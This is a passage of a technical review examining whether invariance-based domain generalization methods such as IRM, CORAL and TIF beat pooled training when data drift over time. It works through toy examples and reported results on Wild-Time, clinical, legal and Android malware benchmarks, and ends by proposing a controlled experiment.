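1. If the representation keeps both coordinates, the best linear classifier points along the normal. This direction is different in every period, so IRM rejects the representation.
2. If it keeps only the position along one direction, at angle $\alpha$, the best multiplier for that feature in period $t$ is $\frac{4}{\pi}\cos(\theta_t - \alpha)$. A cosine takes any given value at most twice per full turn, so the multiplier can't be the same in all five periods.
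3. Only the constant prediction is left, and it is wrong half the time.

When IRM is trained on only the first and last periods, the direction halfway between them satisfies IRM's invariance condition. At $\alpha = 36$ degrees, the multiplier is 1.03 in both periods, so IRM selects the same line as pooled training. This line has an error of 20 per cent in each training period and 70 per cent in period 10. Adding any third period shows that the line is unstable, but IRM then has no other line to select.

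With nonlinear features, IRM can also use a representation that records only which of three parts of the circle an input belongs to. The label was 1 in all five training periods on 30 per cent of the circle, always −1 on another 30 per cent, and changed at some point on the remaining 40 per cent. The changing part consists of two opposite arcs, and opposite points always have opposite labels, so its average label is 0 in every period. The representation therefore satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. If the model predicts 1 or −1 with equal probability on the changing part, its error is 20 per cent in training, 30 per cent in period 6 and 70 per cent in period 10. Pooled training has the same error in periods 6 and 10.

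This example is ideal for forecasting. If the line stopped turning after period 5, the extrapolated model would be wrong half the time by period 10, while the last period's model would make no errors. But Wang and colleagues' bound suggests that forecasting can handle fast drift if the drift is regular. If the line turned by 90 degrees per period, half the labels would reverse each time and gradual self-training would fail, but a forecaster who knew the pattern would still make no errors.

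### Aligning clusters with opposite labels

*Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four training domains, each a cloud of points with variance 1 in both directions. The clouds are centred at $(-3,-3)$, $(3,-3)$, $(-3,3)$ and $(3,3)$. Points have label 1 if they lie to the right of −3 in the two left-hand clouds, or to the left of 3 in the two right-hand clouds. The rule "label 1 if the horizontal coordinate is between −3 and 3" is almost perfect in all four domains.

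Suppose the learner trains on the two lower clouds and aligns them by sliding both to the middle. The clouds now match exactly but their labels are reversed, so any classifier's error rates on the two sum to 100 per cent, as in the sliding example. Here alignment has prevented the learner from using a rule that would also have worked in the two unseen domains.

Alignment can be harmful, as the example shows, but it doesn't have to be. The absolute value of the horizontal coordinate has the same distribution in both training clouds, and the rule "label 1 if it is below 3" works in all four clouds. Ordinary training would also show that the slid features are useless, because both training domains have labels.

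More generally, they define a training domain's *adaptivity gap* as the error that the domain's own best classifier makes in the target. Their bound on the target error adds a weighted average of these gaps to the model's reweighted training errors. In the rotating example, the gaps to period 6 fall from 50 per cent for period 1 to 10 per cent for period 5. The average gap is 30 per cent with equal weights and 10 per cent with all the weight on period 5.

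To reduce the gap, Zhang and colleagues train a separate classifier for each domain, then use the incoming test inputs to choose among the classifiers and adapt them. This method relies on feedback, and unlabelled inputs would not help in the rotating example because they look the same in every period.

### Keeping part of what changes

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, argue for keeping the changing features. They prove that, in the kind of Gaussian data used to analyse IRM, every period has a classifier using both stable and changing features that outperforms the best classifier using only the stable ones. Their method, MISTS, learns the two kinds of feature separately, discourages overlap between them, and lets the classifier change from period to period.

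The theorem guarantees that a better classifier exists, but not that it can be found from past data. Suppose a stable feature has average 1 for label 1 and −1 for label −1, and a changing feature had the same averages in the past. Both have variance 1. The table gives percentage accuracy when the stable feature has weight 1 and the changing feature has one of three fixed weights.

| Weight on changing feature | Link stays the same | Link disappears | Link reverses |
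|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| ½ | 91 | 81 | 67 |
| 1 | 92 | 76 | 50 |

After a reversal, a classifier that subtracted the changing feature would again be 92 per cent accurate. The theorem guarantees that this classifier exists, but a learner without feedback lacks the information to choose it.

Defenders of invariance can reply that a guaranteed 84 per cent may be worth losing eight points in a good year. No classifier can guarantee more than 84 per cent if the link might disappear, because only the stable feature would be informative without it. If the link will either stay the same or reverse, giving the changing feature full weight yields higher average accuracy than ignoring it only when the link is more than 81 per cent likely to stay the same.

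The strength of this reply depends on how informative the stable features are. A guarantee of 84 per cent accuracy justifies removing the changing features, but in the rotating example exact IRM with linear features guarantees no better accuracy than random guessing.

A weight of ½ is often a sensible compromise. Compared with full weight, it does about one point worse if the link stays the same and 17 points better if the link reverses. It does better than ignoring the feature if the link is more than about 71 per cent likely to stay the same.

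The 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues shows how quickly a little tolerance can pay off when the label is a number, such as a house price. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the label and the date, and suppose the inputs determine both. If the features reveal nothing about the average date, they can explain at most a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variance in the label. If they may explain a share $\alpha$ of the variance in the date, with $\alpha \le \rho^2$, the limit rises to

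$$1 - \rho^2 - \alpha + 2\alpha\rho^2 + 2\rho\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, fully invariant features keep at most 64 per cent of the variance in prices. Features that explain 10 per cent of the variance in dates can keep up to 90 per cent, and features that explain 36 per cent can keep all of it. The features can reach these limits if they follow a normal distribution. However, the limits measure how well the features explain past prices. The extra 26 percentage points come from the part of the price that is linked to the date, and that link may change next year.

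In practice, most alignment is partial, because a moderate weight on the alignment penalty leaves some of the changing information in the representation. As with IRM's penalty, this weight is hard to choose without data from the target domain.

### Invariance when every moment is its own domain

A method can also discard useful features by misjudging which ones change. Dividing time into many short periods makes this more likely, because each period then contains few examples. With 49 images per period, the measured accuracy of a cue that is right 75 per cent of the time will typically vary by about six percentage points from one period to the next through chance alone.

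In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between domains. When a fixed total of $n$ examples is divided among $m$ domains, the part of the penalty due to chance grows like $m^2/n$, while the part due to real differences grows like $m$. They proved that, in a simple model with one stable and one changing feature, V-REx prefers the changing feature with probability at least 1/4 once $m$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt n$.

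V-REx and IRMv1 can fail when the training data is split into many domains. One experiment split the 50,000 training images of Coloured MNIST into more and more domains. With 1,024 domains, test accuracy fell to 51.7 per cent for V-REx and 50.4 per cent for IRMv1, about the same as guessing.

Their own method, CIL, turns the comparison round. IRM asks whether the average label for given features changes with the date. CIL asks whether the label helps to guess the date once the features are known, which can use all the examples of a class together. One network $h$ predicts the date $t$ from the features, another network $g$ predicts it from the features and the label, and the penalty is the difference between their errors:

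$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(Z)-t)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(g(Z,Y)-t)^2\big]$$

Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 95, 90 and 85 per cent of cases in three successive periods with equal numbers of cases. The average period number is then 2.33 when the cue and label disagree and 1.96 when they agree, so a disagreement suggests a later date. Knowing the label therefore helps in guessing the date from the cue, and training penalises the cue for this.

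Lin and colleagues prove that, if the two networks are flexible enough, the penalty is zero exactly when the average date given the features is the same for every label. They also bound the sampling error by a term that shrinks as the total number of examples grows, however many dates there are. CIL was 67.2 per cent accurate on the split version of Coloured MNIST.

An equal average date is a weaker condition than a stable link. If a cue agreed with the label in 90, 60 and 90 per cent of cases over three successive periods, the average date would be 2 for both agreements and disagreements, and CIL would accept the cue. CIL would also accept the 36-degree direction in the rotating example, which IRM rejects when it has all five periods. The turns before and after period 3 mirror each other, so they cancel out and the average date is 3 for both labels at every position along that direction.

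The table gives the percentage accuracies Lin and colleagues report on three practical data sets. "Best other" is the most accurate rival method on each data set. The rivals include IRMv1, V-REx and GroupDRO.

| Task | What serves as the date | Pooled | Best other | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a house costs more than average | Year built | 73.9 | 75.4 | 79.3 |
| Whether an insurance claim is fraudulent | Customer's age | 72.8 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
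| Whether a server's load will exceed a threshold | Minute of the day | 57.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |

These gains are useful, but only the first task resembles predicting for a later period. In the server test, the model was tested on the hours from 10:00 to 15:00 and trained on the rest of the day, so it had data from before and after those hours. CIL also assumes that a stable and informative feature exists. On another version of Coloured MNIST, with 1,000 domains, such a feature would allow 75 per cent accuracy, but CIL reached only 57 to 60 per cent.

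### Invariance between neighbouring periods

Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Non-stationary Domain Generalization*, require less invariance. They assume that some mechanism turns each period into the next, possibly in a different way each time, and they learn an imitation of this mechanism from the past. For a model trained on imitated data, they prove a bound on the average error over the future periods:

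$$\text{future error} \;\le\; \text{error on imitated past periods} + 5\sqrt2\,C\,D + \Phi + \text{sampling term}$$

$C$ is the largest possible loss, and $D$ is the average distance between each past period and its imitation. $\Phi$ combines two measures of how much worse a candidate mechanism can perform in the future than in the past, one for its imitations and one for the models trained on them.

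The bound is a reason to choose the mechanism that best imitates the past. Pham and colleagues show that one can do this by first reweighting the examples so that neighbouring periods have the same label rate, and then matching the inputs within each class. For the hospital, each patient from the first period who returned would get a weight of 2.5, and each who did not would get 0.625. Both periods would then have a label rate of 50 per cent, and alignment would no longer necessarily lose 30 points.

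AIRL aligns the learned features of consecutive periods only, using feature extractors and a classifier that change over time. In the rotating example, turning the inputs of period 1 by 18 degrees makes them match those of period 2 in both classes, so the alignment loses nothing. The relationship between the label and an input's position relative to the moving line stays the same. To use this relationship in period 6, the learner still has to predict where the line will be.

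The theorem leaves this prediction to $\Phi$, which nobody can measure in advance. If the candidate mechanisms include both "keep turning" and "turn for five periods, then stop", the two fit the past equally well, so $\Phi$ has to allow for the one that turns out to be wrong. The theorem also defines the model for each future period using an imitation made from the real data of the period before. Without feedback, those data exist only for the first future period, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover predictions two or more periods ahead.

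## Results on data that changed over real years

The theorems and examples so far show that invariance can protect a model's accuracy or greatly reduce it, depending on how the data drift. To find out which happens in practice, researchers take data collected over many years, train models on the earlier years and test them on the later ones.

### Six tasks from Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind with Wild-Time, which has five data sets. One, a set of hospital records, supplies two tasks. The table gives the scores of models trained on pooled data, both on held-out data from the training years and on data from later years. Scores are percentage accuracies, except for mortality, where they are the area under the ROC curve times 100.

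| Task | Prediction | Training years | Test years | Held-out past | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Satellite images | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Mortality | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
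| HuffPost | One of 11 news categories, from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| arXiv | One of 172 subjects, from a paper's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

(The main text of the paper gives different years for the satellite images, but the image counts in its appendix match the years shown here.)

The average drop on Wild-Time is 11.5 points. This probably overstates what a typical choice of years would give, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of dates for splitting each data set and kept the one with the largest drop. They also left out a rainfall data set because it showed no clear drop, and a drug-molecule data set because it changed too suddenly. Wild-Time therefore tests how methods cope with pronounced, mostly gradual drift, but doesn't show how common such drift is.

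The later years might also simply be harder to predict. To check this, Yao and colleagues added data from those years to the training set. Pooled training's score rose to 94.6 on the portraits, 91.0 on mortality, 78.1 on HuffPost, 57.8 on the satellite images and 52.1 on arXiv. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the test set contains every example from the later years, and some of those examples may also have been in the enlarged training set. On readmission the score fell from 61.3 to 57.2, so a lack of recent training data doesn't explain the drop on that task.

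### Invariance methods against pooled training

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO need separate domains, so the researchers treated each run of several consecutive periods as one domain and added "-T" to the methods' names. They also counted LISA, which trains on blends of two examples with the same label, as an invariance method. Fine-tuning was incremental, one period after another, and SWA is a form of weight averaging.

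The table gives average scores for the later years, with the standard deviation over three random seeds after the ± sign.

| Method | Portraits | Satellite | Readmission | Mortality | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 79.5 ± 6.2 | 54.1 ± 0.3 | 61.3 ± 3.5 | 72.9 ± 9.0 | 70.4 ± 1.2 | 45.9 ± 1.0 |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 ± 2.2 | 49.4 ± 0.4 | 57.3 ± 4.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 42.3 ± 0.6 |
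| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 ± 1.7 | 43.9 ± 0.6 | 56.1 ± 4.4 | 76.9 ± 4.7 | 69.5 ± 0.5 | 39.1 ± 0.5 |
| IRM-T | 80.5 ± 3.5 | 45.0 ± 1.2 | 56.5 ± 3.4 | 76.2 ± 6.3 | 70.2 ± 1.1 | 35.8 ± 0.9 |
| LISA | 83.7 ± 4.6 | 52.3 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 1.0 | 76.3 ± 8.9 | 70.0 ± 0.6 | 47.8 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 ± 1.5 | 44.2 ± 0.6 | 62.2 ± 3.7 | 63.4 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 0.1 | 50.3 ± 0.4 |
| SWA | 84.3 ± 3.1 | 54.1 ± 0.2 | 59.9 ± 5.5 | 69.5 ± 1.6 | 71.0 ± 0.1 | 44.4 ± 0.8 |

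With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/3}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the methods' standard deviations. On mortality, CORAL-T leads pooled training by 5.1 points, but the standard error is 5.4, so the lead may be due to chance. On arXiv, IRM-T trails pooled training by 10.2 points, with a standard error of only 0.8.

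By this measure, the portraits, the two hospital tasks and HuffPost provide little evidence about whether invariance helps. The results are much clearer on the satellite images and arXiv, where CORAL-T, GroupDRO-T and IRM-T all do worse than pooled training, by 3.6 to 10.2 points. The one fairly clear gain for an invariance method is LISA's 1.9 points on arXiv, though LISA doesn't compare domains with one another.

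The invariance methods don't do much better on worst-period scores either. GroupDRO is designed to protect the worst domain, yet GroupDRO-T beats pooled training's worst-period score only on mortality, by 71.4 to 65.8. CORAL-T has the highest average on mortality, 78.0, but its worst-period score of 64.8 is slightly lower than that of pooled training. Mortality has only two test periods, so these figures put CORAL-T's better period at 91.2, which is oddly higher than the 88.8 it scored on held-out data from the training years.

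CORAL-T and IRM-T seem to fail on arXiv in different ways. CORAL-T was almost as accurate as pooled training on held-out past titles, 53.3 against 53.8 per cent, but lost more accuracy than pooled training did in the later years. IRM-T scored 46.3 per cent on past titles, so it was already much less accurate before any drift. On the satellite images, IRM-T lost less accuracy over time than pooled training, 1.6 points against 4.0, but it started 11.5 points lower and so was still about 9 points behind in the later years.

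Better tuning or longer training might have narrowed these gaps. Yao and colleagues list the same IRM penalty weight, 1.0, for all six tasks, although they describe a search over settings. The arXiv models trained on 6,000 batches of 64 titles, or 384,000 in all, from a training set of just over a million. This limit would put methods that learn more slowly at a disadvantage.

### Incremental training

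The paper's table contradicts the claim in its text that incremental methods such as fine-tuning do worse than invariance methods on every task except the portraits. On arXiv, fine-tuning scores 50.3 per cent, 2.5 points more than LISA and 14.6 more than IRM-T. On readmission, a variant called EWC, which limits changes to weights that mattered in earlier periods, has the highest score of all, 66.4. On mortality, though, incremental methods score about ten points less than pooled training.

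Incremental training ends with the most recent data, so it favours the latest period. This helps when recent titles resemble future ones more than old titles do. The arXiv result also held with larger networks. With BERT, fine-tuning scored 51.0 per cent, LISA 49.1 and pooled training 47.5.

Yao and colleagues also ran a test in which the model receives each period in turn and predicts the next few, such as the next ten years for the portraits. They report that most results agree with those from the fixed split.

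### Time windows as domains

One possible reason for the invariance methods' poor results is that Yao and colleagues formed the domains from overlapping time windows. For the portraits, each window covers five years, so 1930–1934 and 1931–1935 are separate domains that share four years.

Suppose $m_t$ is the average of some feature in year $t$, and every year has the same number of examples. For windows of $L$ years, the averages of two neighbouring windows differ by

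$$\frac{m_{t+L} - m_t}{L}$$

If the feature rises by the same amount every year, this difference equals one year's rise, so overlapping windows preserve a steady trend. But if the feature fluctuates at random around a constant level, the typical difference between neighbouring windows is $1/L$ of that between neighbouring years, or a fifth for the portraits.

IRM needs departures from a steady trend to rule out unstable combinations of features, but windows average out much of this variation.

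Windows can make an unstable cue look stable. For HuffPost, each window covers two years. If some words pointed to the right news category 95 per cent of the time in election years and 85 per cent in the years between, every window would show 90 per cent, and no penalty on differences between windows would detect the change. However, longer windows contain more examples, which reduces chance differences between them.

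Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with non-overlapping windows. In each cell below, the first score is for overlapping windows and the second is for non-overlapping ones.

| Task | Pooled training | CORAL-T | GroupDRO-T | IRM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 79.5 | 77.5 / 76.0 | 77.1 / 76.9 | 80.5 / 77.2 |
| Satellite | 54.1 | 49.4 / 49.9 | 43.9 / 48.7 | 45.0 / 49.7 |
| Readmission | 61.3 | 57.3 / 54.9 | 56.1 / 54.0 | 56.5 / 54.3 |
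| Mortality | 72.9 | 78.0 / 71.6 | 76.9 / 72.8 | 76.2 / 73.1 |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 70.1 / 68.1 | 69.5 / 68.4 | 70.2 / 69.6 |
| arXiv | 45.9 | 42.3 / 42.1 | 39.1 / 36.1 | 35.8 / 38.9 |

Using separate rather than overlapping windows lowered the score in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The gains on mortality almost disappeared, and no method clearly beat pooled training on any task. Overlap therefore doesn't explain why the invariance methods did badly, although it may have hurt them on the satellite images. Shortening the windows changed little in most cases. For the portraits, shortening them from five years to two lowered the scores of CORAL-T and IRM-T by about a point or less and that of GroupDRO-T by 3.6 points. For the satellite images, shortening them from three years to two raised IRM-T's score by 3.5 points.

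Separate windows leave very few domains. The 11 training years of satellite images contain three full windows, and the four years of HuffPost contain two. In theory, IRM needs more domains than there are changing features, and headlines surely have more than two changing features. The hospital records give admission dates only to within three years, so their training data cover only two periods.

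These experiments are therefore a poor test of the theory behind IRM, which assumes many distinct domains. They are more useful for judging what an operator could expect in practice, since an operator with four years of headlines would also have too few domains.

Small domains are also a problem. When Yao and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the data instead of 90, the accuracy of pooled training on the portraits fell by only 2.5 points, to 77.1 per cent. CORAL-T fell to 59.7 per cent and IRM-T to 60.5, with standard deviations of 10 and 7 points. This fits Lin and colleagues' analysis, in which differences due to chance outweigh the real ones when each domain has few examples.

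Yao and colleagues suggest that the set of invariant features may change over time, so that a feature is stable for one stretch of years and unstable in the next. A method would then have to replace the features it relies on at the right times, and past data can't show when the next replacement is due.

### Clinical records

Hospital models can also fail after deployment. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* describes a widely used sepsis model that the company Epic developed on data from 2013–2015. The model performed worse than expected and produced many false alarms on 2018–2019 data from Michigan Medicine.

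Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested whether learning invariant properties across time periods could prevent such failures. On a variety of tasks, such as predicting mortality, length of stay, sepsis and the need for invasive ventilation, these methods produced less robust models than pooled training, according to a brief summary by Yao and colleagues that gives no figures. The study used MIMIC-IV, the same database as Wild-Time's hospital tasks, so it extends the evidence to new tasks but not to another hospital.

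Pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled health records may be more promising. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, which proposes a model with causal-invariant features, reports that earlier work found models pretrained this way to be more robust over time.

### Legal texts

In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) ran a similar comparison on six tasks in which a document can have several labels. Two tasks use British legislation (UKLEX) and two use European Union legislation (EURLEX), with one task in each pair using a small set of topics (S) and the other a medium-sized set (M). The last two use cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR). Task A is to identify the articles that the court found a state had violated, and task B is to identify those that the applicant said it had violated.

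The first experiment tested whether recent data are more useful than old data. For each task, one model was trained on the older half of the training documents and another on the more recent half. The recent half's vocabulary was closer to that of the test years, and the model trained on it scored higher on every task. Training on both halves gave even higher scores, so the older documents were outdated but still useful.

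The main test trains a model on all documents up to some date, evaluates its label predictions for the next period, and then moves forward in time. The table gives the average micro-F1, times 100. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones, and micro-averaging counts every label decision equally. The last column shows results for a LoRA update trained on each period in turn.

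| Task | Pooled training | CORAL | GroupDRO | IRM | Incremental with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKLEX (S) | 83.9 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| UKLEX (M) | 75.9 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| EURLEX (S) | 78.2 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| EURLEX (M) | 66.2 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 67.2 |
| ECHR (A) | 69.3 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| ECHR (B) | 74.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

In Santosh and colleagues' figures, all three invariance methods beat pooled training on ECHR (A), IRM by 7.0 points. This is an exception to their statement that all the invariance methods did worse than pooled training in this test. IRM's gain seems to come from common articles, because it scores 48.7 to pooled training's 51.4 on macro-F1, which weights rare and common articles equally.

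On the other five tasks, the invariance methods are between 0.3 and 5.6 points behind. Incremental training with LoRA beats pooled training on all six tasks, though by only 0.3 points on ECHR (B). Santosh and colleagues suggest that CORAL does badly because it suppresses the differences between periods, whereas the model should be adapting to those differences. The domains were overlapping time windows, as in Wild-Time, so the same doubts about them apply.

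### An invariant malware detector

The best positive result for invariance over time comes from Android malware. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, collected 357,344 apps from 2014 to June 2025, 48,707 of them malicious. They trained detectors on apps from 2014 alone and tested them on every later month without retraining.

The ten features that best separated malicious from harmless Android apps in 2014 kept separating them in later years, which gave a reason to expect stable features. But a detector trained in the ordinary way also relied on features that didn't last. The code of Airpush, a family of adware, changed when Android restricted background activity, but later versions still fetched adverts from a web address and showed them from the background.

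The table shows the average monthly macro-F1 score, times 100. Macro-F1 weights malicious and harmless apps equally. The first three methods use the same neural network. APIGraph groups programming functions with similar meanings, so a renamed function matters less. The last two columns show a linear detector with and without T-stability, a method that restricts features whose behaviour changes over time.

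| Test year | Pooled network | APIGraph | TIF | Linear | Linear with T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 92.8 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| 2017 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| 2019 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| 2021 | 68.9 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| 2023 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| 2025 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 63.6 |

TIF beats the pooled network in every year, by 6.9 points at first and by about three to four from 2020 onward. Its standard deviation over three seeds is 0.4 to 1.1 points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gains. TIF also improved two detectors based on other kinds of features, each by about six points in 2015 and about four in 2025. The 2025 row is less reliable than the others because that year's data contain only 116 malicious apps.

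The results for T-stability look much like the fading-cue example. It lowers the linear detector's score by 3.4 points in the first year, starts to help between 2018 and 2019, and raises the score by 7.1 points by 2021, when it almost equals TIF. An operator who retrains every year would see only the loss, but one who can't retrain for six years would do much better with it.

Zheng and colleagues also tested TIF separately on malware families that were in the training data and families that weren't. Across the tests, its relative gain averaged 5.8 per cent for known families and 3.2 per cent for new ones, as one would expect if new families share some but not all of the known families' behaviour.

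### What TIF does differently

TIF divides the training year into 12 months, which don't overlap, and trains in two stages:

1. Within each month, learn to classify the apps, with an additional contrastive loss that groups similar apps of the same class together.
2. Keep the network's weights but restart the optimiser.
3. Continue training on all months together with the same two losses and an invariance penalty.

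The contrastive loss gives each class several learned reference points, because malware consists of many families that may have little in common. Each app's membership is split among the reference points in its class, and the loss is lowest when one share is close to 1. With two reference points, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.69, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Two more terms keep the reference points within a class apart and keep the two classes apart.

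The invariance penalty, averaged over $E$ months, is

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \big\lVert \nabla_{s_e \mid s_e=1.0}\, R_e(s_e \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2$$

The penalty in Zheng and colleagues' printed algorithm is the same as IRMv1's, except that it is divided by $E$. They present their separate multiplier $s_e$ for each month as an improvement on IRMv1's single multiplier for all domains. But both penalties measure the gradient in each domain at a multiplier of 1, and the algorithm resets every $s_e$ to 1 before using it. The method's novelty must therefore lie mainly in the rest of the training procedure.

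The paper's own ablation tests support this. The table compares scores with and without the penalty, both for contrastive training in the first stage only and for contrastive training in both stages.

| Test year | Pooled network | First stage only | First stage, with penalty | Both stages | Both stages, with penalty (TIF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| 2017 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 81.5 |
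| 2019 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| 2021 | 68.9 | 70.4 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 71.7 |
| 2023 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 66.5 |

In 2015, contrastive training alone accounts for 5.4 of TIF's 6.9 points, and the penalty adds the other 1.5. How the penalty's benefit changes in later years depends on which stages use contrastive training. If only the first stage uses it, the benefit grows from nothing in 2015 to 2.7 points in 2021, as advocates of invariance would predict. The benefit peaks earlier when both stages use it, and has disappeared by 2021.

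The length of the domains matters about as much as the penalty. Dividing 2014 into quarters instead of months lowers the 2015 score from 92.8 to 91.5 but raises the 2021 score from 71.7 to 75.0. Four groups of equal size do about as well as quarters in 2015 but score 63.4 in 2023, slightly less than the pooled network. An operator in 2014 would have had no data from later years to test which division would still work in 2023.

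The main comparisons don't include plain IRM, CORAL or GroupDRO, so they can't show whether TIF succeeds where those methods would have failed. Zheng and colleagues ran all the experiments themselves and planned to release the code and data once the paper was accepted. The penalty's contribution is the least certain part of the result, so a replication should start there.

### Which results stand

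The finding that CORAL and IRM rarely beat pooled training over time has held up well, including in Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison. The broader claim that no method consistently beats pooled training is now harder to defend. On Wild-Time's data, newer forecasting and averaging methods beat pooled training in most comparisons, although pretraining may have leaked information about the test years. Incremental training also did better on most of the legal tasks.

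Invariance has worked where strong features plausibly keep their meaning. Adware, for example, has to display adverts whatever the version of Android. In Lin and colleagues' house-price experiment, where the domain was the year of construction, a large house presumably costs more than a small one whenever it was built. In arXiv titles, by contrast, the words that identify a subject drift, and a million training examples didn't help IRM.

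This explanation was devised after the results were known, and ECHR (A) doesn't obviously fit it. Invariance improved results on findings of a violation and worsened them on applicants' complaints, but nothing suggests that the findings are more stable over time than the complaints.

### An experiment to settle the question

TIF and the ordinary network differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show whether invariance across periods is what helps. A better experiment would compare four models with the same network and the same two-stage training:

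1. one without an invariance penalty,
2. one with the penalty and the true months as domains,
3. one with the penalty and the dates shuffled among the apps,
4. one without the penalty, trained on the months in order.

The third model is the important control. Shuffled months differ in distribution only by chance, so the penalty can't expose drift and can only act as a general restraint on the network. If the second model beat the third on later years, the comparison between real periods would explain the difference. If they tied, TIF's gains would come from better training.

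*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) provides two useful reference points. The lower one is a regularly retrained detector, which any new method should beat to be worth using. The upper one is a detector trained partly on samples from the test period, which shows how much improvement is possible. If the two score almost the same, the test period has little drift, so a tie between methods does not show that they handle drift equally well.

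Three seeds would not be enough, because with the variation that Yao and colleagues found on the portraits, each method would need about 23 runs for a three-point difference between IRM-T and pooled training to be twice its standard error. More seeds also don't make up for testing on only one stretch of future data. Zheng and colleagues trained only on 2014, but their data would allow the same experiment to start from 2015, 2016 and each later year. At each starting point, researchers should choose the domain length and all other settings using only earlier data, and report scores separately for one, two and five years ahead.

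It would be good evidence that invariance helps in malware detection if using the real months gives better results than using shuffled ones from most starting points, with a larger gap at longer horizons. The same experiment on arXiv titles would then show whether the benefit extends to data where the meaning of the features drifts.
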